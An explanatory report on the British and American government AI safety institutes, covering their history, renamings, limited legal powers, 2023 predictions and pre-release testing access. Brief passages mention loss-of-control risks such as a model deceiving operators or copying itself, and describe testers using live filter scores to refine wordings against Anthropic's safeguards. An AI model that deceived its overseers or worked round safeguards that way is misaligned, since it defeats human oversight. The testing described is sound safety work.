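# Government AI safety institutes: what was predicted and what they became

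## What is a government AI safety institute?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence models and advises ministers, other agencies and sometimes the public on what it finds. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in autumn 2023, and several other governments followed. Both bodies have since changed their names, the American one twice, and neither name now includes "safety". They test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a determined user can get round its developer's protections. Neither has the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

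### Frontier models and evaluations

The institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write computer code, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so nobody can list its uses in advance. The boundary of the frontier is vague. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which UK ministers presented to Parliament when they set up the British institute, acknowledges that the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" are contested and that both are used for the cutting edge of the technology. It also lets the institute examine narrow systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm is high.

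The frontier also moves quickly. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) with those of closed models (which stay on a company's own servers). Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the frontier closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

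An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the American institute and published in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. Accuracy was generally around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that had seen them in training would score well from memory.

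A test like this is meant to estimate "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. A score on written questions is indirect evidence of uplift because nobody in the test tries to make anything.

Other evaluations look quite different. The British government's 2023 paper had four areas in view:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or mass disinformation;
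- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them, by hand or with automated tools;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people intervene.

In the same paper, officials wrote that an evaluation was not "a pass/fail test", that testing might miss the full extent of a model's abilities, and that the institute would not certify any system as safe. That caution is sound, because testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may not have found the right way to draw it out.

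### Testing before release and after it

Pre-deployment testing means testing by outsiders before a company makes a model generally available. The company will already have run its own tests. It has had the model since the first day of training and knows how it was made, but it also has a launch date and competitors. In 2023 the British government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that no outsider could verify the results. The complaint that developers were "marking their own homework", which appears in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, became the standard argument for a public tester. Officials also argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because those tests need very sensitive knowledge.

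Testers don't need permission to assess a model once it is public. The American institute assessed GLM-5.2 this way after the Chinese company Z.ai released it as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Some questions can only be answered after release, because a model's effects on society show up in usage data and incident reports. But findings are less useful at this stage. A company can still repair or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix a fault before anyone exploits it, and gives a government time to prepare if the fault can't be fixed. However, testers then depend on the company, which decides what they can see and for how long.

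In both countries, this is usually based on a voluntary agreement, in which a company agrees in writing to share models with an institute but no court can enforce the terms. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the American institute's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before deployment, assessment afterwards, and joint research on capabilities and security.

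### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with the aim of building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Markson reports in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, when it published its first progress report.

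Prime Minister Sunak announced the plan to turn the taskforce into an institute on 26 October 2023, and launched the institute on 2 November at the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park. Sources differ on the date of the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine places it in Sunak's closing speech at the summit. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) gives 26 October. It is a letter that Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a House of Lords committee on 2 November.

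The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the AI Safety Institute, Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board moved across with them. The promise of public money, which had begun with £100 million for the Taskforce, also carried over. The ministry kept the Taskforce's other jobs, which were to find uses for AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute therefore had a narrower brief, which was to run evaluations, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. In its third progress report, almost eight months after the team started work, the institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

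### An institute inside a standards agency

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. To help carry out the order, his administration announced an American AI safety institute two days later (Akin, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a department agency that works on measurement science and technical standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the institute in England, where they were attending the summit.

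Britain started with a team of researchers and looked for models to test, while the United States put its institute in NIST, a standards agency, and had to add the testers. The American institute's first tasks, which suited NIST, were to develop standards for testing models, work out how to authenticate AI-generated content, provide test environments for researchers and evaluate the most advanced models. The day after the institute was announced, NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a consortium that it described as a core element of the institute. The British government named the American institute as a partner that same day, though it was still only a plan. Raimondo later appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

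### The names

Both bodies were originally called the AI Safety Institute, so writers often distinguish them as UK AISI and US AISI. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and kept the initials. Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

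The American institute's latest name comes from an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". CAISI became CAISSI, and by 16 October it was issuing guidance under that name with two other federal agencies, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reported. Since the order, American official documents have used "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, while researchers usually keep the word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

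| Country | Name | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Foundation Model Taskforce | April to September 2023 |
| Britain | Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 |
| Britain | AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| Britain | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | since February 2025 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 |
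| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | since autumn 2026 |

The Trump administration renamed the American AI safety institute, but its main role remained "more or less the same," according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (June 2025).

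### What the law lets them do

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it lacks the separate legal standing that many British regulators have. The 2023 paper ruled out giving it a regulatory role or any responsibility for release decisions. It also has no legal power to compel companies to share models or anything else, and only legislation could change this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It therefore relies on companies' goodwill. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly welcomed it at the launch, and the leading companies had already pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce. This reliance proved a weakness in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their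 own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. CAISI is not a regulator, though outsiders often take it for a watchdog. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examines foreign models for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST also assigns it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

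The US institute has a weaker basis than the British one in one respect, because it was created because of an order from Biden that Trump revoked in his first week back in office. It survived because the new administration chose to keep it. Trump addressed early access to models in an executive order of June 2026, but only in soft terms. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order "encourages" developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days with a model before its release.

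A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must by law send its trial evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for approval. By contrast, an AI company may release a model that no institute has seen. If an institute finds a fault in a model, it can tell the company, but the company decides what to do about it. The law does not require either institute's approval, whatever influence the institutes have in practice.

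### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations, often set up with British help, in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that year, Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November 2024, and France followed early in 2025. The figure of ten is only a rough count, because governments have used the label for quite different things.

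Raimondo announced plans for an international network of institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Not all of them had an institute, and the U.S. Department of Commerce described the network as one of institutes "and other government-backed scientific offices".

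Testing of unreleased models is well documented only for the British and American bodies. Singapore came closest at first, when its media and technology regulator agreed in November 2023 to work with UK AISI on tools and skills for evaluating frontier models. The agreement did not include a promise that companies would hand over their models. The other institutes can draw on British work. Several run their evaluations on Inspect, a free software framework that UK AISI wrote, and the British government promised in 2023 to share test results, when it could do so securely, with countries where a model was due for release.

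## What did sceptics and proponents predict?

Few of the statements that politicians, executives and researchers made about the institutes in 2023 and 2024 were forecasts, meaning claims about the future that events could prove wrong. Ministers mostly made promises and expressed hopes. Critics mostly gave warnings, which are hard to score because a government may follow the critic's advice and so prevent the trouble. Several people proposed new laws, and their proposals show what powers they thought a public tester would need. Nobody quoted below gave a probability. Their statements have to be turned into answerable questions before they can be compared with events.

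### Proposals for licences

In the United States, the debate began with a proposal for a licensing agency, a much stronger idea than an institute. On 16 May 2023, almost six months before Raimondo announced the US AISI, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, AI researcher Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

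Marcus asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's. If a product was going to a hundred million people, he told Kennedy, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The developer would submit a safety case (an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms) for qualified outsiders to judge. An agency would then monitor the model in use and could recall it.

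Senator Mazie Hirono told the witnesses that she could not imagine a licensing scheme for so vast a tool. Altman answered that he wanted one not for what models could do at the time, but for the approach of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. His written evidence was more cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended only that the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements above "a crucial threshold of capabilities".

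Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, went further on 8 September 2023. Their framework, a one-page document from Senator Blumenthal's office, would have made companies register sophisticated general-purpose models with an independent oversight body. It gave GPT-4, which was already on sale, as its example. The body could have audited developers, who would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents to get a licence. Blumenthal called the framework the first blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of that year.

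Licensing also had support outside the Senate. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, backed licences for models like GPT-4 in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. Congress did not create the licensing body, and the US AISI started with none of its powers. These proposals are therefore not predictions about the institutes, but they set a high standard for a real check on companies.

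### What Sunak promised

Rishi Sunak also based his case for the UK AISI on distrust of companies' own tests, but he drew a different conclusion. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, he complained that developers were "marking their own homework". He added that they did not always understand what their models could become capable of and were competing to build the best ones quickest.

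Sunak proposed no law and promised "not to rush to regulate", because he did not see how Parliament could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. He said the government would first learn to test the models itself. The institute would find out "what each new model is capable of" and explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Taken literally, he was promising to test every new model for all of these risks. He also claimed that the companies had already given Britain "privileged access to their models".

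A week later, at Bletchley Park, governments and companies agreed on testing. British officials described the agreement more strongly in some statements than in others that same day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government, in its summary as chair, wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models.

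The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the fuller record of the session, is milder. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but is not on this list. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test models, and they planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The companies accepted that they should test their models, but none committed to handing over a specific model by a specific date in a specific form.

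One promise with a date was that the UK AISI would have its evaluations ready in time for the models companies released in 2024. The UK government said this included open-source models. The institute kept the main part of that promise when it began testing models before deployment.

Sunak also made one real forecast that day, telling reporters that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary eventually but that it was better for now to move quickly without laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. Officials went further than the agreement justified when they wrote in a UK government press release that responsibility for determining the safety of frontier models would no longer sit "solely with the companies". Yet the paper that set up the institute denied it any responsibility for release decisions, so the institute would check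 the models but companies would still make the final decision.

### Raimondo's version

Gina Raimondo announced the American institute at the same summit on 1 November 2023. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," she told the audience, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. Laurie Locascio, who ran NIST, predicted in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement that the institute would "harness talent and expertise from NIST and the broader AI community".

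According to a later TIME article, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, President Biden had said two days earlier that companies must "share rigorous independent test results" to prove that their systems posed no national security or safety risk. He was describing an obligation, but Raimondo's institute had to ask companies for their models, which fits her milder phrase "step up".

By May 2024 the department had a fuller plan, summarised in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The US AISI would test advanced models, write guidelines and do technical research. It had opened an office in the San Francisco area to recruit there. The department listed the lack of standardised metrics and "underdeveloped testing and validation methods" among the problems the institute would have to solve. Raimondo also hoped that safety would help the industry grow,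 saying "Safety fosters innovation." That claim is hard to test because any growth in the industry has many other causes.

### Labour's promise of a law

In Britain, the Labour opposition wanted to go further than Sunak. On the day he launched the UK AISI, Labour promised to require companies to report to the government before they trained models above a certain capability level, and to run safety tests under independent oversight, as LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported.

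In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, made the promise more specific. He told the BBC that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", so that companies would have to release all their test data, according to National Technology News' *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government*. In June he said that Labour would keep the institute and "put it on a statutory footing". He presented this as a modest change. Davies (2024), in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, reports him saying that the party did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, only to make sure that companies kept to its standards and that newcomers to the market knew they were backed by law.

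The promise lost detail once Labour was close to power. The manifesto, quoted in Computer Weekly, offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, mentioned requirements on those developers. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, found no details of these requirements in the speech or its briefing notes. In December 2024 Kyle, by then the minister, told lawmakers that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing than under the existing voluntary arrangement. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) also reported his plan to place the institute at arm's length from government.

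Companies can leave a voluntary code, and new entrants need never join it. The government could have enforced a law in court, even one that copied the code word for word. Parliament has not passed such a law, so this promise counts as unkept, and sceptics of voluntary testing have not seen a statutory version tried.

### Doubts about access and about the tests

Some sceptics objected to the whole approach. Within hours of Sunak's Royal Society speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised the idea that nobody understands AI. He called it "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), since researchers had spent years explaining how these systems work and mapping their social and ethical risks. If he was right, the main reason for testing first and legislating later does not hold, at least for harms that researchers had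 already documented. Sunak's argument is stronger for abilities that no model had yet shown, because researchers had little to study.

An opinion piece about the summit, published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, came close to a forecast. It said such policies would make it easier for companies to hide their products from scrutiny, leaving them little reason to look for the real dangers, which tend to appear only when people use a product. It compared the situation with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanuts carried salmonella although the firm worked under a certification system. When tests came back positive, its chief executive ordered staff to test again until they got a negative result. The comparison fits a company that runs its own tests better than it fits a government tester. It applies to an institute only if the company controls which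 model the institute sees, and when.

In *Safety first?* (May 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body with no part in the government's testing, argued that the access on offer let testers observe only how a system behaved. Without knowing what was in the training data, they would find it "very hard" to tell whether a model had unforeseen or dangerous capabilities. Many of the evaluators its researchers interviewed also thought that existing tests suited companies better than regulators or the public. Companies had commercial reasons to test for performance and for faults that might embarrass them, so a public tester that used their methods would miss what those methods weren't designed to measure.

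Its longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), followed in July. The researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. They concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe, and that governments need other tools alongside them. The British government had already conceded that evaluations had this limit when it wrote that its own were not pass-or-fail and would not certify anything. The disagreement was over whether a government could do without the other tools for the time being. Elliot Jones, one of the study's authors, said in an August podcast episode that assessments might take some time to become as robust as people hoped (Frazier, Jones and Patja (2024), *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current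 Limitations of AI Testing*).

In the TIME article, Beth Barnes of METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, made a more specific prediction. METR's testers give a model generous advantages and see whether it can copy itself and act without supervision. If it comes nowhere close, they can be fairly confident that it, and even a slightly stronger version, would fail in the real world. Barnes expected METR to become less sure of such assessments as models improved. Her reasoning applies to any tester who infers safety from a model's failures, because a near miss is much weaker evidence of safety than a complete failure.

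### Doubts about capacity

Marc Warner, whose company Faculty AI was helping the UK AISI with its work, told the Guardian in early 2024 that the institute could end up "on the hook" for examining a great many models. He feared that officials would find themselves "red teaming everything", which means attacking every model as a malicious user would to find its weaknesses. A backlog could then build up because, as the Lifeboat Foundation quoted him, "they don't have the bandwidth to get to all the models fast enough".

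Warner wanted the UK AI Safety Institute to set standards and let other governments and companies test against them. His warning was aimed at Sunak's phrase about "each new model". The institute partly addressed it by announcing that it would concentrate on the most advanced systems and by releasing its Inspect software for others to use. It still tested models itself, however, so Warner's question about the backlog remained fair.

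In Washington, sceptics worried about funding. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, a paper from April 2024, describes the evaluation and auditing work that Biden's order gave to NIST as an "(unfunded) mandate". This concern applied less to Britain, which had funded its taskforce before the institute existed. At the hearing in May 2023, Senator Chris Coons had complained more broadly that America's existing regulators were "under-resourced" and lacked the legal powers they needed. He was speaking months before the US AISI existed, but his remark applied at least as well to the institute, a new body inside a standards agency that has no power to regulate.

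Pay was also a problem, because both institutes needed people whom the leading companies wanted to hire, and neither government could match what those companies paid. The issue had come up briefly at the Senate hearing, where Altman replied "I love my current job" when Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing.

### Fears of a gatekeeper, and of abolition

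Other critics worried that public testers would end up with too much power. Montgomery, the IBM executive, told the senators that she did not think the country needed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones, and argued that existing regulators could start at once while a new body would cause delay. Kennedy warned that members of Congress who did not understand AI might still regulate it "in a way that could hurt this technology". When Marcus proposed a review like the drug agency's, Kennedy said he was not sure he agreed.

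Kennedy and Montgomery were reacting to the idea of a licensing agency, and neither institute became one. Their objection can still apply to a voluntary tester. If ministers, investors or large customers come to expect a clean report before a launch, a company without one is at a disadvantage even though no law requires it. Waiting for the report would also cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Sunak tried to prevent this with his "presumption to encourage" innovation, and his officials stated in the founding paper that the institute would not regulate. Supporters of licensing also feared that companies would come to control the agency meant to oversee them, so Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

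The US AISI faced a threat that its British counterpart did not, because the Republican Party's 2024 election platform promised to repeal the presidential order behind it. The platform did not promise to close the institute, but it was reasonable to expect closure to follow, since without a statute the institute would need the new president's support. Trump revoked the order but kept the institute under another name. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would formally establish the body, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. A statute would make it harder for a later president to abolish the institute.

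### Five questions

After the British AI Safety Institute's first year, its staff wrote that there had been "no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be". There was also no agreed measure of success, and the people quoted above were often judging different things. Their statements fall under five questions, which need separate answers for Britain and the United States. The answer is "partly" if an institute meets only part of a standard.

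| Question | Yes, if | No, if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the institute get access? | It regularly tests new frontier models from most of the leading companies before release, with enough time and information to run its own tests | It sees only an occasional model, or sees most models when the public does |
| Did it gain expertise? | It can hire and keep specialists who run evaluations in its main risk areas and finish before release | It relies on companies' own results, or lacks the staff or money to finish its work in time |
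| Did it stay independent? | It chooses its tests and reports unwelcome results without a company or politician overruling it | A company or politician decides what it may test or report |
| Did its findings change releases? | Companies delayed, restricted or altered several models because of what it found, and there is evidence of the link | Companies released their models as planned, or no evidence connects the changes to its findings |
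| Could it stop a release? | A company needs its approval, in law or in practice | A company can go ahead against its advice |

Judging the institutes' access by Sunak's phrase "each new model" would be unfair, because nobody could meet that standard. Requiring only a single test would be too lenient, because a company could supply one model for publicity and withhold the rest. Access to models from most of the leading companies is roughly what the Bletchley statement implied, given the firms behind it. Both institutes have since tested models before release.

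The standard for expertise includes timeliness because Warner warned about timing. Even highly skilled testers would not address his concern if they reported a month after the launch. Headcount alone is therefore weak evidence that an institute meets the standard, though it is a start. The UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

Independence is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. The UK AISI calls itself an independent evaluator, but it publishes only some of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Both policies are defensible, but together they prevent readers from checking whether an unwelcome finding went unpublished. Independence therefore has to be judged by visible events, such as a company refusing a test or a government blocking one. Critics in 2023 mostly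 worried about pressure from companies. Pressure from politicians also bears on independence. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the White House asked American companies to hold models back from the British testers.

It is also hard to show that an institute's findings changed a release, because the company might have found and fixed the same fault through its own tests. The most convincing evidence would be a fault that the company missed and the institute found, followed by a public statement from the company of what it changed. A system card that only mentions government testing does not show that the testing changed anything. Evidence of a change would help test the assumption behind Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework, which is that an outside marker would affect the result.

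Not everyone would count a "yes" to the fifth question as a success. Altman, Marcus, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted some public body to have this power, the British government promised that its institute would not have it, and Kennedy and Montgomery doubted that any new agency should. In law the answer is still "no" in both countries. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that even the federal reviews Trump ordered in June 2026 are voluntary. The standard includes the words "or in practice" because a White House that can persuade companies to wait may not need a statute.

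## Did the institutes get to test models before release?

Both institutes have tested unreleased models from leading companies, but neither has ever had a right to do so. Their access has depended on what the companies, and lately the White House, would allow. Companies promised access to Britain first, and the United States got its promises in signed agreements in 2024.

### The promises of 2023

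In May 2023, before the British institute existed, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. They agreed to give the government early access to their newest models so that experts could test them for safety. This account comes from ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian version of an article in TIME. Sunak made the promise public in June at London Tech Week, where, according to the New Statesman, he said the labs were "committed to give early or priority access".

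That wording left open whether testing would happen before release. "Early" suggests access to a model that the public can't use yet, but a company could give a government team "priority" access to a model already on sale.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak told reporters that the new institute would assess models before companies deployed them. UKTN (2023) noted that it was unclear whether this would be voluntary or binding. The plan was voluntary, and its written record did not commit any company to handing over any particular model.

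The UK government's statement as chair said that governments recognised a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the other companies whose models Britain wanted to test were American. The statement also said that a government keeps its duty to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country, wherever they were built. Britain could therefore claim an interest in American models, but the wording gave the US government a better claim to test them. Meta used an argument of this kind against the British institute within six months, and an American official used it again in 2026.

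That year, seven large AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to SC Media's summary, they promised to put safety first, share information with government and academia, and be open about their models' capabilities and limitations. The summary includes no promise to give a government an unreleased model.

### April 2024

Politico published the first public check on the British promise in April 2024. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the UK AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute any time to test it. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Claude 3 the most powerful language model then available to the public. Its summary of Politico's report also included the companies' reasons.

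Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules, although the two governments had already agreed to work together on testing. Unnamed people at the laboratories worried that trade secrets might leak and that testing would slow their launches.

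Some of these objections are better than others. Clark's is practical, and a new team could be expected to run into it. Somebody has to set up a secure connection, agree what the testers may see, and find time to test after a model is finished and before the company wants to sell it. A government can work on those problems, but it can do much less about Meta's objection, because Meta is not a British company. The worry about launch dates is the conflict of interest that led Sunak to want an outside tester.

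It is harder to say whether the companies broke a promise. The Center for AI Safety concluded that they could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business. Readers of the newsletter on an online forum then questioned whether the companies had made a commitment at all. One suspected that the story had been exaggerated as people repeated it. Another pointed to Sunak's speech at Bletchley and thought there had probably been a verbal agreement whose details nobody ever published. A third thought the only agreement was the loosely worded one from the Bletchley session. The newsletter's editors rewrote their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

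The verbal agreement seems the most likely of these. A company that Politico accused of breaking an understanding could have replied that there wasn't one, but no reply in the summary said that. Companies that had signed nothing specific could still ignore the understanding without penalty, which is roughly what sceptics of voluntary testing had expected.

The UK AISI had announced some weeks before Politico's report that it was testing models before deployment. Both accounts can be true if the models came from Google.

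### Signed agreements in Washington

The American institute avoided this embarrassment, mainly because it had promised less. It was still being set up when Politico published its report. On 29 August 2024 it announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each would let the institute receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

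That last provision helped Britain. Four months earlier, Politico had reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was giving the British institute models before release. Now both had agreed to a testing arrangement in which Britain was a partner.

The announcement left out most of the details needed to judge how useful the agreements were. It didn't define a "major" model, set a minimum number of days for testing, mention safeguards, or say whether a company could object to what the institute published. Both memoranda were voluntary, so either side could withdraw.

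In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security document that, according to ПульсХаб, gave the American institute the additional tasks of testing new models for safety and working with the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, on classified evaluations. Few other civilian testers could offer companies that kind of expertise, and companies could not easily reproduce it.

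Staff of both institutes soon ran their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before the company released it on 22 October 2024. They published a joint report on 19 November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its general release on 5 December, and reported on 18 December. Because the reports came out two to four weeks after the models, they were less helpful to people deciding whether the models were safe to use. Anthropic, however, received the institutes' findings before its launch.

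By January 2025 the UK AISI had tested 16 models, only some of them before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supplied models. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore changed their practice within about a year of the summit, although no new British law required it.

### How deep the access went

The value of access depends heavily on which version of a model testers get and how long they have with it. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers who see an early version may be measuring something the public will never use. Testers may also need more than a few days to find out what a model can do.

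A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse a tester's, and the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. A thorough evaluation therefore needs at least two versions of the model, one with the refusals and filters removed to measure its capabilities and one with them in place to test the safeguards.

A tester who can only query a model has to judge it from its replies. With access to the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, a tester could also retrain it or study its internal workings while it answers.

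The institutes described their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some detail. They ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to do with software tools, and attacked its protections. They also ran some of the same tests on the previous version of the model and two OpenAI models for comparison. All of these methods rely on observing what a model does, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had called that kind of access too shallow a few months earlier. The institutes were vague about the number of days they had, writing only that they worked for a limited period with finite resources, and they called the findings preliminary. Their test of o1 covered three of these areas and left out the safeguards.

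Access became deeper after that, at least with Anthropic. In September 2025 the company described what it had given both institutes while they tested the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes received prototypes of the filters before launch, several configurations of the system ranging from no protection to full protection, and internal documents on how the protections worked. They could also see in real time the score a filter gave each message, which helped them tell whether a new wording had come closer to getting through, even if it was still blocked. Anthropic had an interest in describing the arrangement favorably, but its account is specific.

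According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements that the American institute, CAISI, signed in May 2026 similarly allow developers to supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, but do not require them to.

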